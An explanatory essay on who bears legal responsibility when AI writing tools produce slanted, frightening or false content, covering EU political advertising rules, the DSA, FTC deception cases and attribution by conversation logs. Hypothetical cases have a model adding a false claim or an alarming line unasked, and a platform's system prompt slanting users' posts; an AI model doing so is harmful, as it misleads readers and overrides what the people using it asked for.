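Most of the EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Paid political messages, and messages from political parties and candidates, generally need a label and a notice that identifies who paid and which election or vote the message concerns. The rules exclude opinions that people express in a personal capacity. Advertisers must say whether they used AI to target an advertisement, but the regulation doesn't require them to say whether AI wrote it. A party that pays to promote a frightening post about the toll must identify itself, whether the frightening framing came from a volunteer or a model.

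The DSA comes closest to dealing with slant across many posts. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X and LinkedIn, must assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on freedom of expression, civic discourse and elections. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues think that slanted edits could have such effects, but that nobody has yet established the causal link. They also doubt that judges would treat slant as a systemic risk if the content isn't false or misleading.

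They may be slightly too pessimistic about the second point. The DSA refers to "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on civic discourse. That wording doesn't require falsehood, so a large experiment showing that a platform's writing tool shifts its users' opinions would strengthen the case considerably. In practice, getting the data would be hard. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

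### When attribution changes the outcome

Suppose a campaigner against a road toll tells a model to "warn people what this will do to our high street" and publishes the result. A log of the conversation would show that the campaigner wanted the alarming tone, which matters to anyone deciding whom to criticize. If the model had suggested the idea earlier, that might soften the criticism, but the campaigner still chose to publish the warning. The log will often make no legal difference, because frightening people about a toll is lawful political speech. If the campaigner had instead written "the council has taken bribes", the people accused could sue the campaigner whether or not the model had suggested the claim.

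The same evidence could decide a private dispute. Suppose an advertising agency has promised a client not to frighten customers, and its advertisement for smoke alarms includes the line "your family is next". The agency has a good defence if the client's own staff asked the tool for a frightening advertisement. But if the agency's tool added the line unasked, the agency broke its promise, because it used a tool that didn't produce the kind of advertisement it had agreed to deliver.

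Suppose a seller gives the model accurate notes for an advertisement and the model adds a false claim. In an FTC case against the seller, attribution has little effect on whether the advertisement was deceptive. It may affect the penalty, and it matters a great deal if the seller wants to recover money from the developer. The seller would have to show that the claim wasn't in the notes and that the contract or the law makes the developer liable for it. Software contracts often exclude this liability, so the seller could bear the whole loss even after proving that the model added the claim.

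One false claim proves little about the developer, since any model makes mistakes. The individual log connects the model to this advertisement. If repeated tests showed the same kind of false claim, and the developer had received complaints and ignored them, that would be evidence that the developer knew about the problem. The tests would also show that it should have expected such claims.

Attribution matters most when a platform's instruction causes the slant. The pattern can exist without a false statement in any post, and the people who published the posts may have had no way to notice it. Comparing the tool's output with and without the instruction shows whether the slant comes from the instruction or the model, which determines the remedy. The platform can delete a sentence from its system prompt in minutes, while a tendency in the model may require retraining or a different model.

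Under current law, even a conclusive comparison may not lead to a penalty. In the United States, the comparison would be most useful if the FTC adopted its proposed policy and courts accepted it. In the EU, a regulator would still need to show that the slant creates a systemic risk. Until then, the comparison mainly gives users a reason to switch tools and journalists a specific question to ask the company.
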